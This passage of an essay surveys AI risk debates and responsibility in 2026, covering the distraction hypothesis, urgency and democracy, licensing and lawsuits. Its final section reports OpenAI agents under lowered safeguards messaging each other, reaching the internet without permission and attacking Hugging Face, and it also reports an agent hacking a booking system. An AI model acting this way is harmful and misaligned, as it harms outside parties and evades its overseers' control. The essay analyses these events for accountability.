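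Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, used to believe the distraction argument but has publicly said he was wrong. He thinks the evidence goes against it both for individuals' opinions and for the influence of campaigning groups. In his view, campaigners against present harms and campaigners against future harms have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. That order required companies to report on their most powerful models and agencies to address discrimination in housing and the justice system.

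Talk of extinction died down during the quiet period before September 2026. If it had been the main obstacle to protecting people from present harms, protection should have improved a good deal in that time. Progress was mixed. Deepfake laws spread, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in November the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. Trump wanted American dominance in AI, and the Commission wanted to make life easier for European companies. Both reasons are much closer to the enthusiasts' than to the catastrophists'.

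Critics may reply that catastrophists and enthusiasts both accept the industry's account of AI. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* complains that even politicians who distrust the industry, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, have accepted its claim that a transformation is imminent. On this view, it matters little whether a politician expects paradise or extinction, because either expectation makes the companies' products seem more important than their conduct. This may be true, but the complaint is about belief in powerful AI rather than fear of it, and it depends on AI being less transformative than the companies say.

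In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the country had a strict safety regime. If Congress now spends its time on such proposals while bills about workplace surveillance or benefit fraud software die in committee, critics will have evidence, which they have so far lacked, that attention to future AI displaces attention to present harms.

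### Whether it diverts money and talent

Charities that fund work on AI don't seem to share one fixed budget. The funding analyst Stephen McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy, probably the largest funder of research on catastrophic AI risk, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. That November, when public alarm about extinction was near its height, ten other foundations promised more than $200 million for AI that serves the public, with attention to democracy, workers and civil rights. In October 2025 a coalition of foundations called Humanity AI promised $500 million over five years for similar purposes. These donors were mostly different from those who fund work on extinction, and their pledges grew while both subjects were in the news. Because the totals cover different kinds of work, we can't use them to judge whether either side gets its fair share, but they don't suggest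 that one has deprived the other of money.

Researchers seem to be divided in much the same way. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and about 5 percent of the papers accounted for over 85 percent of the links between them. Researchers who collaborate mostly within their own field probably don't often switch to the other, though a student choosing a career might still go where the jobs are. Nobody has followed enough careers to know how often that happens.

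Inside companies, work on AI's present harms and work on its future risks have both faced stronger competition from products than from each other. Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in March 2023 while it was putting OpenAI's models into its software. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team that worked on controlling superintelligence, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company then had. In 2025 the largest American technology companies spent roughly $400 billion on data centres and other capital investment, about 4,000 times what Humanity AI plans to spend in a year.

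The distraction hypothesis therefore has little support in public opinion and only scattered support in policy and funding. Critics who want more money and better laws for people harmed by AI have a good case that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Robodebt's victims, for example, deserved compensation regardless of what anyone thought about superintelligence.

### Price's reply

In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped found a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, thinks some critics make a basic mistake about risk. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. An emergency department admits many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home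 one patient with a heart attack would be much worse.

Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger* to show how people get this wrong. In January 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could damage the rubber seals in its rockets. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. The managers had estimated the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers later told the physicist Richard Feynman that they estimated it at about 1 in 100.

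Price suggests that we should demand that AI be at least as safe as commercial flying, which he estimates has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He concludes that setting aside the risk of extinction requires a very strong case, much stronger than the one needed to take it seriously. He points out that *Nature*'s editors had assembled no body of expertise that could justify confidently setting the risk aside.

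Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. He replies that the shuttle engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people who can't avoid a decision have to use the rough judgements they have. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities of huge disasters count, a stranger could make us do anything by threatening a big enough disaster. Price agrees that this would be a problem for tiny probabilities, but the ones AI researchers give are far from tiny.

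He also rejects the choice that *Nature* offered. Decisions about today's AI limit what people can do about tomorrow's, so he wants the same community to work on both.

In reply, critics have questioned whether the danger is plausible enough to be given a probability. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that many defined AI by comparing it with people or attributing consciousness to it, and that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They argue that the futures described in this literature can be neither proved nor disproved, and that writers too easily slide from "if this happened" to "this will happen". They would rather start with how people build and use AI now, because any future AI must develop from that.

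Their sample limits what this can prove. They searched the literature in September 2024 and left out books, blogs and papers without peer review, although they acknowledge that such work dominates the debate. This excluded much of the best technical research as well as much of the worst speculation. Since then, researchers have also been able to reason from the misbehaviour of real models rather than from thought experiments alone, though that misbehaviour doesn't prove that AI could cause extinction.

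Price and his opponents also differ about whom to trust. He advises decision-makers to listen to experts, particularly when the message is unwelcome. Ball thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable on this subject, and complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at 10 percent. Bender, quoted in *Prospect*, says that countering the companies' power takes many kinds of expertise. A linguist or a sociologist may well know more than an engineer about how institutions will use a system, but that is no reason to ignore an engineer who says that nobody knows how to control it.

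A more promising reply for the critics accepts Price's principle and asks what follows from it. The principle tells us when to take a risk seriously, but not how much to spend on it. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the number of lives it would cost, and r the share of the risk that some programme would remove. Let c be the number of lives the same money would save if we spent it on present harms. The programme saves more lives on average if

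p > c / (r × L)

Suppose L is 8 billion and the money could otherwise save 10,000 people. If the programme would remove 1 percent of the risk, it is the better choice as long as the probability of catastrophe is above Price's low bar of 0.0125 percent, or one in 8,000. But if it would remove only 0.001 percent, the probability has to be above 12.5 percent.

So a critic can accept Hubinger's estimate of the danger and still prefer to help people now, if there is good reason to think the proposed safety work would achieve almost nothing. Programmes that address both present harm and future danger don't face this choice. For example, an inspector who finds that a company has turned off its safeguards and left its models able to reach the internet protects the next company in Hugging Face's position, and perhaps many other people.

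## Whether urgency leaves room for democratic choice

Catastrophists, enthusiasts and critics want very different things, but all want action soon. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that this urgency weakens democracy, whoever turns out to be right about AI.

1. All three positions call for immediate action.
2. In an emergency, people assume that they must act and have no time to deliberate.
3. Emergencies concentrate power in those who seem best able to respond.
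4. With AI, those are often the companies that build it.
5. Claims of urgency therefore reduce citizens' choice about AI.

Critics of urgency want citizens to help define the problem as well as choose the remedy, and they think an emergency leaves no time for either. They don't prefer inaction.

### Deadlines and delays

The first premise combines two kinds of urgency. Yudkowsky's warning has a deadline, because a good law is useless once an uncontrollable superintelligence exists. When Gebru, Bender and their co-authors wrote in 2023 that "it is indeed time to act", they meant action against harms that had been going on for years. A law that protects data workers would be overdue next year, but it would still protect them. Andreessen's argument about medicine is similar, since people die during a delay but the cures are still worth having afterwards. His argument about China does have a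 deadline, because he describes a race that one side can win.

Deliberation has a downside in all these cases, but only a deadline can make it pointless. A parliament that spends a year hearing from people wrongly accused because of benefits software leaves others unprotected for that year, but it may write a better law as a result. The study's argument therefore applies mainly to catastrophists and to people who want to beat China.

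Waiting to legislate is also a decision, because companies continue to train and release models while legislators deliberate, and so decide by default. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to get from first draft to law, and ChatGPT was released partway through. At the rate METR has measured, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years. People who object to hasty laws therefore need to say who should decide in the meantime.

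A pause would change that default. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues treat demands to speed AI up and demands to halt it as the same urgency, but the two have opposite effects on how much time people have to think. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have been too short to pass most laws, while the extra year or two that Amodei wants might be enough. But governments would have to impose a pause quickly, and a ban like Yudkowsky's would require inspections and perhaps force. People could gain time to debate AI but lose some control over the officials who enforce the pause.

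### Deliberating in advance

For the second premise, the study quotes *Thinking in an Emergency*, in which the Harvard social theorist Elaine Scarry writes that the "unspoken presumption" in an emergency is that people can either think or act. But Scarry rejects this presumption. She told David Johnson of *Boston Review* that governments often make the "spurious claim" that fast action leaves no time for ordinary deliberation. She thinks people can deliberate beforehand and build their conclusions into procedures. Surgeons, for example, can stay calm in a crisis because they have rehearsed nine of the ten things they must do and have to invent only the tenth.

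Scarry's examples also show that preparation can be democratic. In a 2003 referendum, the Swiss voted to keep a law under which everyone must either build a fallout shelter at home or pay for a place in a public one. The United States built shelters for the president and Congress, and most members of Congress didn't know about theirs.

A legislature could prepare for AI emergencies in the same way. It could decide now who may order a company to shut a model down, how soon a company must report an escape like July's, and which court reviews the order. Such planning works best for foreseeable emergencies, but the 1995 Kobe earthquake suggests that practice also helps with unexpected ones. Japan's 300,000 neighbourhood associations had never rehearsed for an earthquake, but their members were used to sweeping the streets and looking after children and old people. Scarry thinks this habit of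 responsibility carried over to clearing the rubble. Similarly, a regulator whose staff test models every week should cope better with a danger nobody predicted.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

The study's source for the third premise is Jonathan White, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, whose *Emergency Europe* (2015) examined how European leaders handled the euro crisis. In 2012 they used the crisis to justify a treaty that required countries to pass balanced-budget laws. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, said that new parliamentary majorities would not be able to change the limits. The leaders thus responded to an emergency with rules they meant to be permanent.

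White stresses that governments don't have to handle every crisis this way. He also lists limits that some theorists think can make emergency measures acceptable: the measures should only restore the previous state of affairs, they should be temporary, and those who use them should normally be under democratic control. He takes no position on whether these limits are enough.

Time limits and democratic control would suit AI well, even though nobody can restore the world as it was before ChatGPT. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a statute that would set out procedures for emergencies and give Congress a role in each one. Emergency powers would lapse unless increasingly large majorities voted to renew them. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004) criticises the plan for letting ordinary constitutional law give way. An AI pause with the same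 renewal rule would answer Bostrom's worry that a temporary pause might become permanent. It might also end too soon, because a minority of legislators could block its renewal before safeguards were ready.

White's later book, *In the Long Run*, gives a deeper reason why urgency strains democracies. In LSE's *Q and A with Jonathan White on In the Long Run* (2024), he explains that people accept losing an election because they expect another chance. If they believe time is running out, every election looks like the final one and they feel they must win at any cost. LSE's *How ideas of the future can help us find time for democracy* (2024) lists AI among the things that now give people this feeling.

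A catastrophist who expects superintelligence within three years may well find it hard to accept losing a vote on a pause. But White's argument can also support the pause. If defeat is tolerable because voters can correct their mistakes later, then a technology that might end that ability threatens democracy much more than a hurried vote does. This reasoning assumes that catastrophists are right about the danger, which is what the voters would be judging.

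For the fourth premise, the study quotes Benjamin's warning that if "AI evangelists" persuade us that AGI is possible, imminent and dangerous, we may feel compelled to entrust our fate to them. The companies do have the models, chips and many of the specialists. But the same belief can be a reason to take decisions away from the companies, as Yudkowsky wants governments to do.

### The Collingridge dilemma

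Acting early is difficult even when there is plenty of time for debate. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that nobody can foresee how a new technology will affect society, and that by the time people discover its bad effects, so much depends on the technology that control is "extremely difficult" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018).

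Cars are a good example. In 1900 a government could easily have restricted them, but nobody knew which restrictions would matter. In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that exhaust fumes were a major cause of smog in Los Angeles. By then millions of people couldn't get to work without a car, and carmakers and oil companies had plenty of money to resist controls. Catalytic converters, which clean exhaust, became standard on new American cars only in the mid-1970s.

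Regulators did eventually clean up cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that such successes refute the strongest form of the dilemma, in which control always comes too early or too late. Flying became very safe because engineers built in several layers of protection and a few competent organisations ran the system and learned from its failures. But catching up works only if the damage in the meantime isn't sudden or irreversible. The article also counts broad, weakly defined capabilities among the hardest risks to manage, and AI is surely an example.

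Advanced AI resembles aviation in that only a few companies can train the most powerful models, so regulators know where to find them. This advantage disappears when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, that would mean releasing models in stages and keeping the ability to withdraw them.

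Laws should be easy to correct too. Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise the AI Act for sorting uses into risk categories in advance, because a system classed as low-risk may do harm in unexpected circumstances. They would rather have regulators monitor systems in use and reclassify them when necessary.

Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to explain his timing. In 2023 and 2024, he thought detailed laws would probably miss the most important dangers, so Anthropic supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He now considers the dangers clear enough for binding rules. That order is sensible, but waiting made controls harder to impose, as Collingridge described, because companies have since invested so much in AI that they and their shareholders have a strong reason to resist regulation.

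### Whether the future is fixed

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a fixed course to which society can only react. If it were true, voters would have nothing to decide. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues accuse catastrophists and enthusiasts of this view but exempt critics. Oldenburg and Papyshev accuse all three groups, including critics such as DAIR. They read DAIR as expecting AI to reinforce inequality unless people actively contest it.

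That "unless" weakens the charge. Let X be an outcome such as a catastrophe. A determinist thinks X is about equally likely whatever people do:

P(X | people act) ≈ P(X | people do nothing)

Someone who makes a conditional forecast thinks an outcome is likely if people do nothing and much less likely if they act. A doctor who tells a patient that he will lose his leg unless he takes antibiotics isn't a fatalist, because she wants him to take them.

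Yudkowsky's sentence "If we go ahead on this everyone will die" is a conditional forecast. He is extremely confident about what would follow, but he treats going ahead as a choice and wrote the essay to influence that choice.

Andreessen claims in his manifesto that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". This claim is about what technology could do if people built it. He fears that regulators will prevent them from building it, which would make little sense if he thought progress was inevitable.

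DAIR writes that "advancement in science and technology should be based on community needs". This recommendation would be pointless if science could take only one course. The first study was right to exempt critics, but these sentences suggest it should also have exempted the other two camps. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves describe each camp's future as inevitable only if "left unchecked or unaltered" by that camp's remedy.

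Their better complaint is that each camp recognises only one remedy. MIRI, for example, presents a choice between a global off switch and annihilation. If those were the only options, voters would have very little to discuss. But the claim that there are no others needs its own evidence, and Amodei's proposal to slow down without stopping is an obvious candidate for a third.

Companies come closer to determinism when they explain why they keep building AI. A company that says a rival would build the same thing anyway is claiming that its own choice makes no difference. That may be true if the rival is close behind. But the companies could still change the outcome by acting together, and so could a government with authority over them.

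### Who has been deciding in 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts that governments are often slow for good reasons, since they have grave powers and shouldn't use them hastily. But he worries that policy is at least a year behind AI. He wants the government to regulate the most advanced models much as it regulates aircraft. Outside experts would have to test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. He thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments.

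Here the head of a company uses urgency to argue for more public power over his own business, which counts against the study's fourth premise. But the study's concern about who defines the problem applies well to this case. Anthropic wrote the legislative proposal and plans to spend substantial sums promoting it. The proposal's four dangers don't include discrimination, sexual deepfakes or faulty benefits software. Legislators can add these, but they would be starting from a company's list.

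The White House acted sooner than Congress. In June President Trump issued an executive order that planned a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Just Security notes that the order calls the framework "voluntary" and disclaims mandatory licensing, which the president could not lawfully create without authority from Congress. Yet *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models on 12 June, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval by the end of the month. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

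Officials finished the framework by early August but didn't publish it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for its text, the names of its "trusted partners" and the legal authority behind it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found. The pages included a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

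Urgency may explain why a president acts before Congress does, but not why his officials still withhold a seven-page document three months after finishing it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of how the government tests for hacking skills could help hackers. It is much harder to see why the public can't know which law authorises the framework. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether the framework has a time limit or independent review. The secrecy has also concentrated power in the White House more than in the companies.

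The federal agency that tests AI models is poorly placed to provide such a check. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the agency has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its staff now report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the agency more money and influence, but critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. If public bodies can't judge models themselves, they have to rely on what the companies tell them, which makes the study's fourth premise much more plausible.

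Evaluators inside the companies can supply some of the missing knowledge, but so far the companies have set the terms. Anthropic, for example, redacted important evidence from METR's report on its research. Amodei proposes compulsory testing by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Companies could then no longer decide whether they were tested, but legislators would still have to decide how much the public could read.

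On 12 November four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing new models. They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices. In their complaint, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they object that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". One plaintiff, the Heat Initiative, campaigns against harms to children, so the case combines the critics' concerns with the catastrophists'. According to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, another plaintiff wants the freeze to last until the technology is under control and Americans have "a say and a stake in its future".

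A court is a good place to examine an urgent claim, because both sides present evidence, the judge gives reasons and the loser can appeal. It is a worse place to set policy for everyone. San Francisco's voters can remove a local judge at an election, but a freeze would affect patients, workers and companies around the world who have no vote there.

Elected officials have used the courts too. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The judge had not yet ruled, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to pause.

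Voters also had a say in November, when Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, won back control of Congress. Congress had not yet regulated the companies' most advanced work. A law that only listed today's dangers might be out of date by the time the new Congress passed it. Legislators could instead decide who tests the models, who may block them, who hears appeals and when Congress must vote again. They can debate these questions without first agreeing on how fast AI will advance.

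## What each position implies about responsibility

Any rule about who tests AI models, or who may block them, gives particular people a duty. Catastrophists, enthusiasts and critics disagree about who those people should be, what they must do and how soon, and whom they owe it to.

| | Catastrophists | Enthusiasts | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | AI companies, their staff and governments | Builders, investors and regulators | Companies that build AI and organisations that use it |
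| For what? | Preventing a disaster that nobody could undo | Delivering AI's benefits, and not blocking them | Harm already done, and the practices that keep causing it |
| To whom? | Everyone alive, and people not yet born | Above all, people who are ill or poor now | People whom AI has hurt |
| By when? | Before dangerous AI exists | As soon as possible, because delay costs lives | Now, and for many victims it is already late |

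Catastrophists and enthusiasts talk mostly about forward-looking responsibility, and critics mostly about backward-looking responsibility, but each position requires some of both. A critic who wants a company to compensate its victims usually also wants it to stop hurting people, and an enthusiast who calls delay murder is blaming the people who cause it.

### Giving weight to the worse prediction

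The philosopher Hans Jonas defended a duty like the catastrophists' in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), mainly with environmental damage and genetic engineering in mind. Older ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because people could hardly affect anyone else. Modern technology can affect people centuries from now, who can't complain, vote or do anything for us in return. Jonas therefore modelled responsibility on a parent's duty to a newborn, who has done nothing to earn it.

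He also thought that when a technology might threaten humanity's existence and experts disagree about its effects, we should give more weight to the bad prediction than to the good one. He argued that we may gamble only with what belongs to us, and humanity's existence doesn't. He added that people have to avoid the greatest evil in order to live, but don't need the greatest good.

An enthusiast may answer, as Bostrom does, that without superintelligence everyone now alive will die within decades, so not building it is bad too. Jonas would have distinguished the deaths of individuals from the end of humanity. He even thought mortality had value because it makes room for new people who see the world afresh, though that argument won't persuade many people with cancer.

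A harder problem for Jonas' rule is that every option may come with a bad prediction. Doing nothing about AI might lead to extinction, while enforcing a worldwide ban might lead to war or lasting tyranny. The rule also has to require predictions to be minimally plausible, or the most frightening one would always take priority. The rule is a good reason to accept slower progress and outside inspection, but it can't settle whether to go as far as Yudkowsky's ban.

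### Warning while building

People who believe in the danger and work for the companies creating it have the most awkward position. In his September essay, Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's answer was to build carefully and succeed commercially, so that other companies would have to compete on safety.

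The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. A colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only the results matter, George should obviously accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions.

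Even if only the results matter, the argument that others will build superintelligence anyway is incomplete. Suppose that whichever company builds it first has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. A more careful company then joins the race, with a one in three chance of finishing first and a 6 percent chance of causing a disaster if it does. The total risk falls to about 8.7 percent. But an extra competitor also makes the others hurry. If that raises every company's risk by a tenth, the total is about 9.5 percent, and joining still helped. If it raises every company's risk by a fifth, the total is 10.4 percent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. The careful company therefore has to show that its example slows its rivals down, or at least that its competition doesn't speed them up much.

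The argument is also circular when every company uses it. Two men who shoot a third at the same moment can each say that the victim would have died anyway, but we wouldn't acquit them both. A company that builds AI only because its rivals do should at least try to end the race it uses as an excuse. It could promise to stop if the others stopped, and let inspectors check. Amodei's plan, which begins with outside evaluators and moves on to joint limits, goes some way towards this.

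Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, thinks safety-minded staff should stop waiting for such a deal. On 8 October, Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He accepts that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, since it sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model. He rejects the claim that America must beat China, and each company's claim that only it would use AI morally, because he thinks neither country and none of the companies is ready to build AI safely.

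Bengio includes himself among those responsible. He writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved, and told himself that others would fix any catastrophic risks in time. In a CBS News interview the next month, *"We're racing towards huge dangers"*, he said that even the companies' safety researchers contribute to the danger in some ways.

George makes the obvious objection that if everyone who worries about extinction resigns, people who worry less will take their jobs. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was valuable because he still worked there. But leaving doesn't have to mean giving up influence. Benton's *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) explains that he was moving to METR, whose staff now evaluate the companies, because competition pushes every company to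 spend too little on safety. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, went public after he quit. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026), he wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one human error can't cause a disaster.

Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that public criticism works partly because companies fear that their staff will decide they work for the bad guys. If so, a credible threat to resign may achieve more than a resignation, though the threat stays credible only if some people carry it out. People on both sides also have something to gain, which doesn't show that either side is wrong. Anthropic's stock market flotation made many employees rich, which is a reason to stay. Bengio runs a nonprofit,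 LawZero, that wants to hire some of the people he is asking to leave, and Big Technology points out that speaking out against AI companies can be a good career.

Staff who stay have duties that other employees don't. If they think their product might kill everyone, they should tell the public what they know and refuse work that makes it more dangerous. Their company also shouldn't lobby against the controls it says the world needs, as Wiblin accuses Anthropic of doing. By his account, the company circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could stop a model's training only by proving to a single court in Washington that there was an imminent risk. Any such order would expire after 45 days, and states would lose the power to issue their own. There may be honest reasons for these limits, since officials could abuse a power to shut companies down. But a company that warns of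 catastrophe owes the public a particularly good explanation of why it should be so hard for the government to stop training.

### When withholding a benefit is a wrong

Enthusiasts hold people responsible for benefits that never arrive, so their position depends on when an omission is as bad as an act. The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that it sometimes is. In his example, Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes into the bathroom to drown his own cousin for the same reason, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones watches him drown. Jones seems as bad as Smith, even though he killed nobody.

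Jones knows the boy is dying, could save him at no risk to anyone and wants him dead. A regulator who delays a new model doesn't know any of the patients it might have saved, can't be sure it would have saved them and is trying to protect other people. These differences matter more than whether we call the delay an act. But a government that bans a model does more than fail to help. It stops others from helping, so enthusiasts are right that it has to answer for what it blocks.

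Helping some people can endanger others. In an example from Philippa Foot (1967), a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release deadly fumes into the room of a sixth, whom nobody can move. Foot thought the hospital must not make the gas, because the duty not to harm people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. The comparison is imperfect, since advanced AI might harm nobody. We also let lorries deliver medicines even though some lorries will kill pedestrians. But anyone who agrees with Foot should demand a lower risk than the cost-of-delay calculation allows. If causing a death is three times as bad as failing to prevent one, the largest extra risk worth taking to get advanced AI a year sooner is a third of what that calculation allows.

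Enthusiasts who think a regulator needs a good reason to delay a useful model should also think a company needs a good reason to sell one only to a few rich customers.

### The responsibility gap

Critics want someone to answer for what AI has already done. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that this may sometimes be impossible. We usually blame a machine's maker or operator for what it does because they could have predicted and controlled it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, so it would be unfair to blame them, and there is no point in blaming the machine. Matthias, a philosopher, concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

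Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The man hadn't asked for that, and the company that made the agent presumably hadn't foreseen it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility: being to blame for an outcome, being able to explain it to those affected, answering to the public for it, and having a duty to take care in advance. Someone who is not to blame may still have the other three. The company in the fitness case may not deserve blame, but it could still investigate, tell the displaced customer what happened and change the agent.

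Matthias' argument is also weaker after the first incident of a given kind. The owner of a dog that has bitten a postman can't predict which one it will bite next, but he knows that it may bite. Every AI company now knows that agents may break into other people's computers to complete a task. If a company's agents do so next year by a new route, the company can't claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

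In *Justice, injustice, and artificial intelligence*, the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli (2022) argues that a woman whose application is rejected by a sexist hiring system is subject to the power of those who wrote the code and those who decided to use it. This is a good answer to anyone who says the computer made the decision. It doesn't fully close Matthias' gap, because someone can have power without being at fault. The employer may have tested the system carefully and had no reason to suspect it was sexist. But having power can be reason enough to make someone put things right, even if they don't deserve blame.

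Some injustices can't be traced to a single wrong. Iris Marion Young, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. She can't afford a home near her work, spends her savings on a car and then lacks the deposit for the flat she finds. She and her children face homelessness, although everyone she dealt with obeyed the law and most were kind. Young calls this structural injustice and argues that everyone whose ordinary actions help to produce it shares a forward-looking responsibility to work with others to change it. People who have more power, or who gain more from the injustice, have to do more, she argues.

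Hiring software could produce a similar injustice even if none of its code is sexist. Suppose it correctly predicts that people with long commutes leave sooner, and so rejects most applicants from a poor district with bad buses. The programmers, employers and transport officials may all have acted reasonably. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguished decisive from accumulative AI catastrophes, argues in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022) that research on fair algorithms neglects injustices of this kind. The danger in Young's approach is that each person can easily ignore a duty everyone shares. But Young didn't mean the approach to replace blame, so critics can still hold a particular company to account when it has done something wrong.

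### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 were being tested, with reduced safeguards, on how well they could attack software. According to METR's investigation, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, looking for answers to the test. They copied some private data but did little lasting damage.

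OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how much the company's staff knew before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, a team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders who handled that failure didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't connect its own agents to it until 20 July.

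The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, sorted the reactions into three groups that closely resemble the three positions. Some people were delighted that AI had become so good, including Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, who called the agents' independence "mind-blowing". Campaigners against extinction also thought the models were very good, and called again for an international ban on superintelligence. Security specialists thought OpenAI had been bad at its job, and one described the episode as "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

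Among the enthusiasts, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the attack was the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making it harder for people to secure their software. If so, whoever withholds a model from defenders bears some responsibility for the attacks those defenders can't stop. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Delangue praised OpenAI's cooperation and made a related case for openness, saying that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

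Catastrophists worry more about what a more capable group of agents might do than about the stolen data. They want duties that apply before the next test. Within days, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

Klonick sides with the critics. Like Mitchell, she blames OpenAI's poor security, and she argues that a kill switch addresses only the problem as OpenAI described it, a machine too powerful to contain. She would prefer mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of how companies test their models, and liability for harm to outsiders. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' shared message board as the work of several AI "civilizations", others likewise complained that such language distracts from OpenAI's accountability. Fortune's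 *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) accepts that it can, but defends it as a way to help non-specialists understand what happened.

Klonick is right about July's first announcement, though OpenAI's fuller August report did describe many of its own mistakes. But the model's power and the company's carelessness can both explain what happened. We expect more care from someone who keeps a tiger than from someone who keeps a cat, so the more capable the agents were, the worse it was to test them without monitoring. The responsibility gap is therefore small. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the agents' exact route, but the company had asked them to practise attacks, lowered their safeguards and missed signs that they were getting out.

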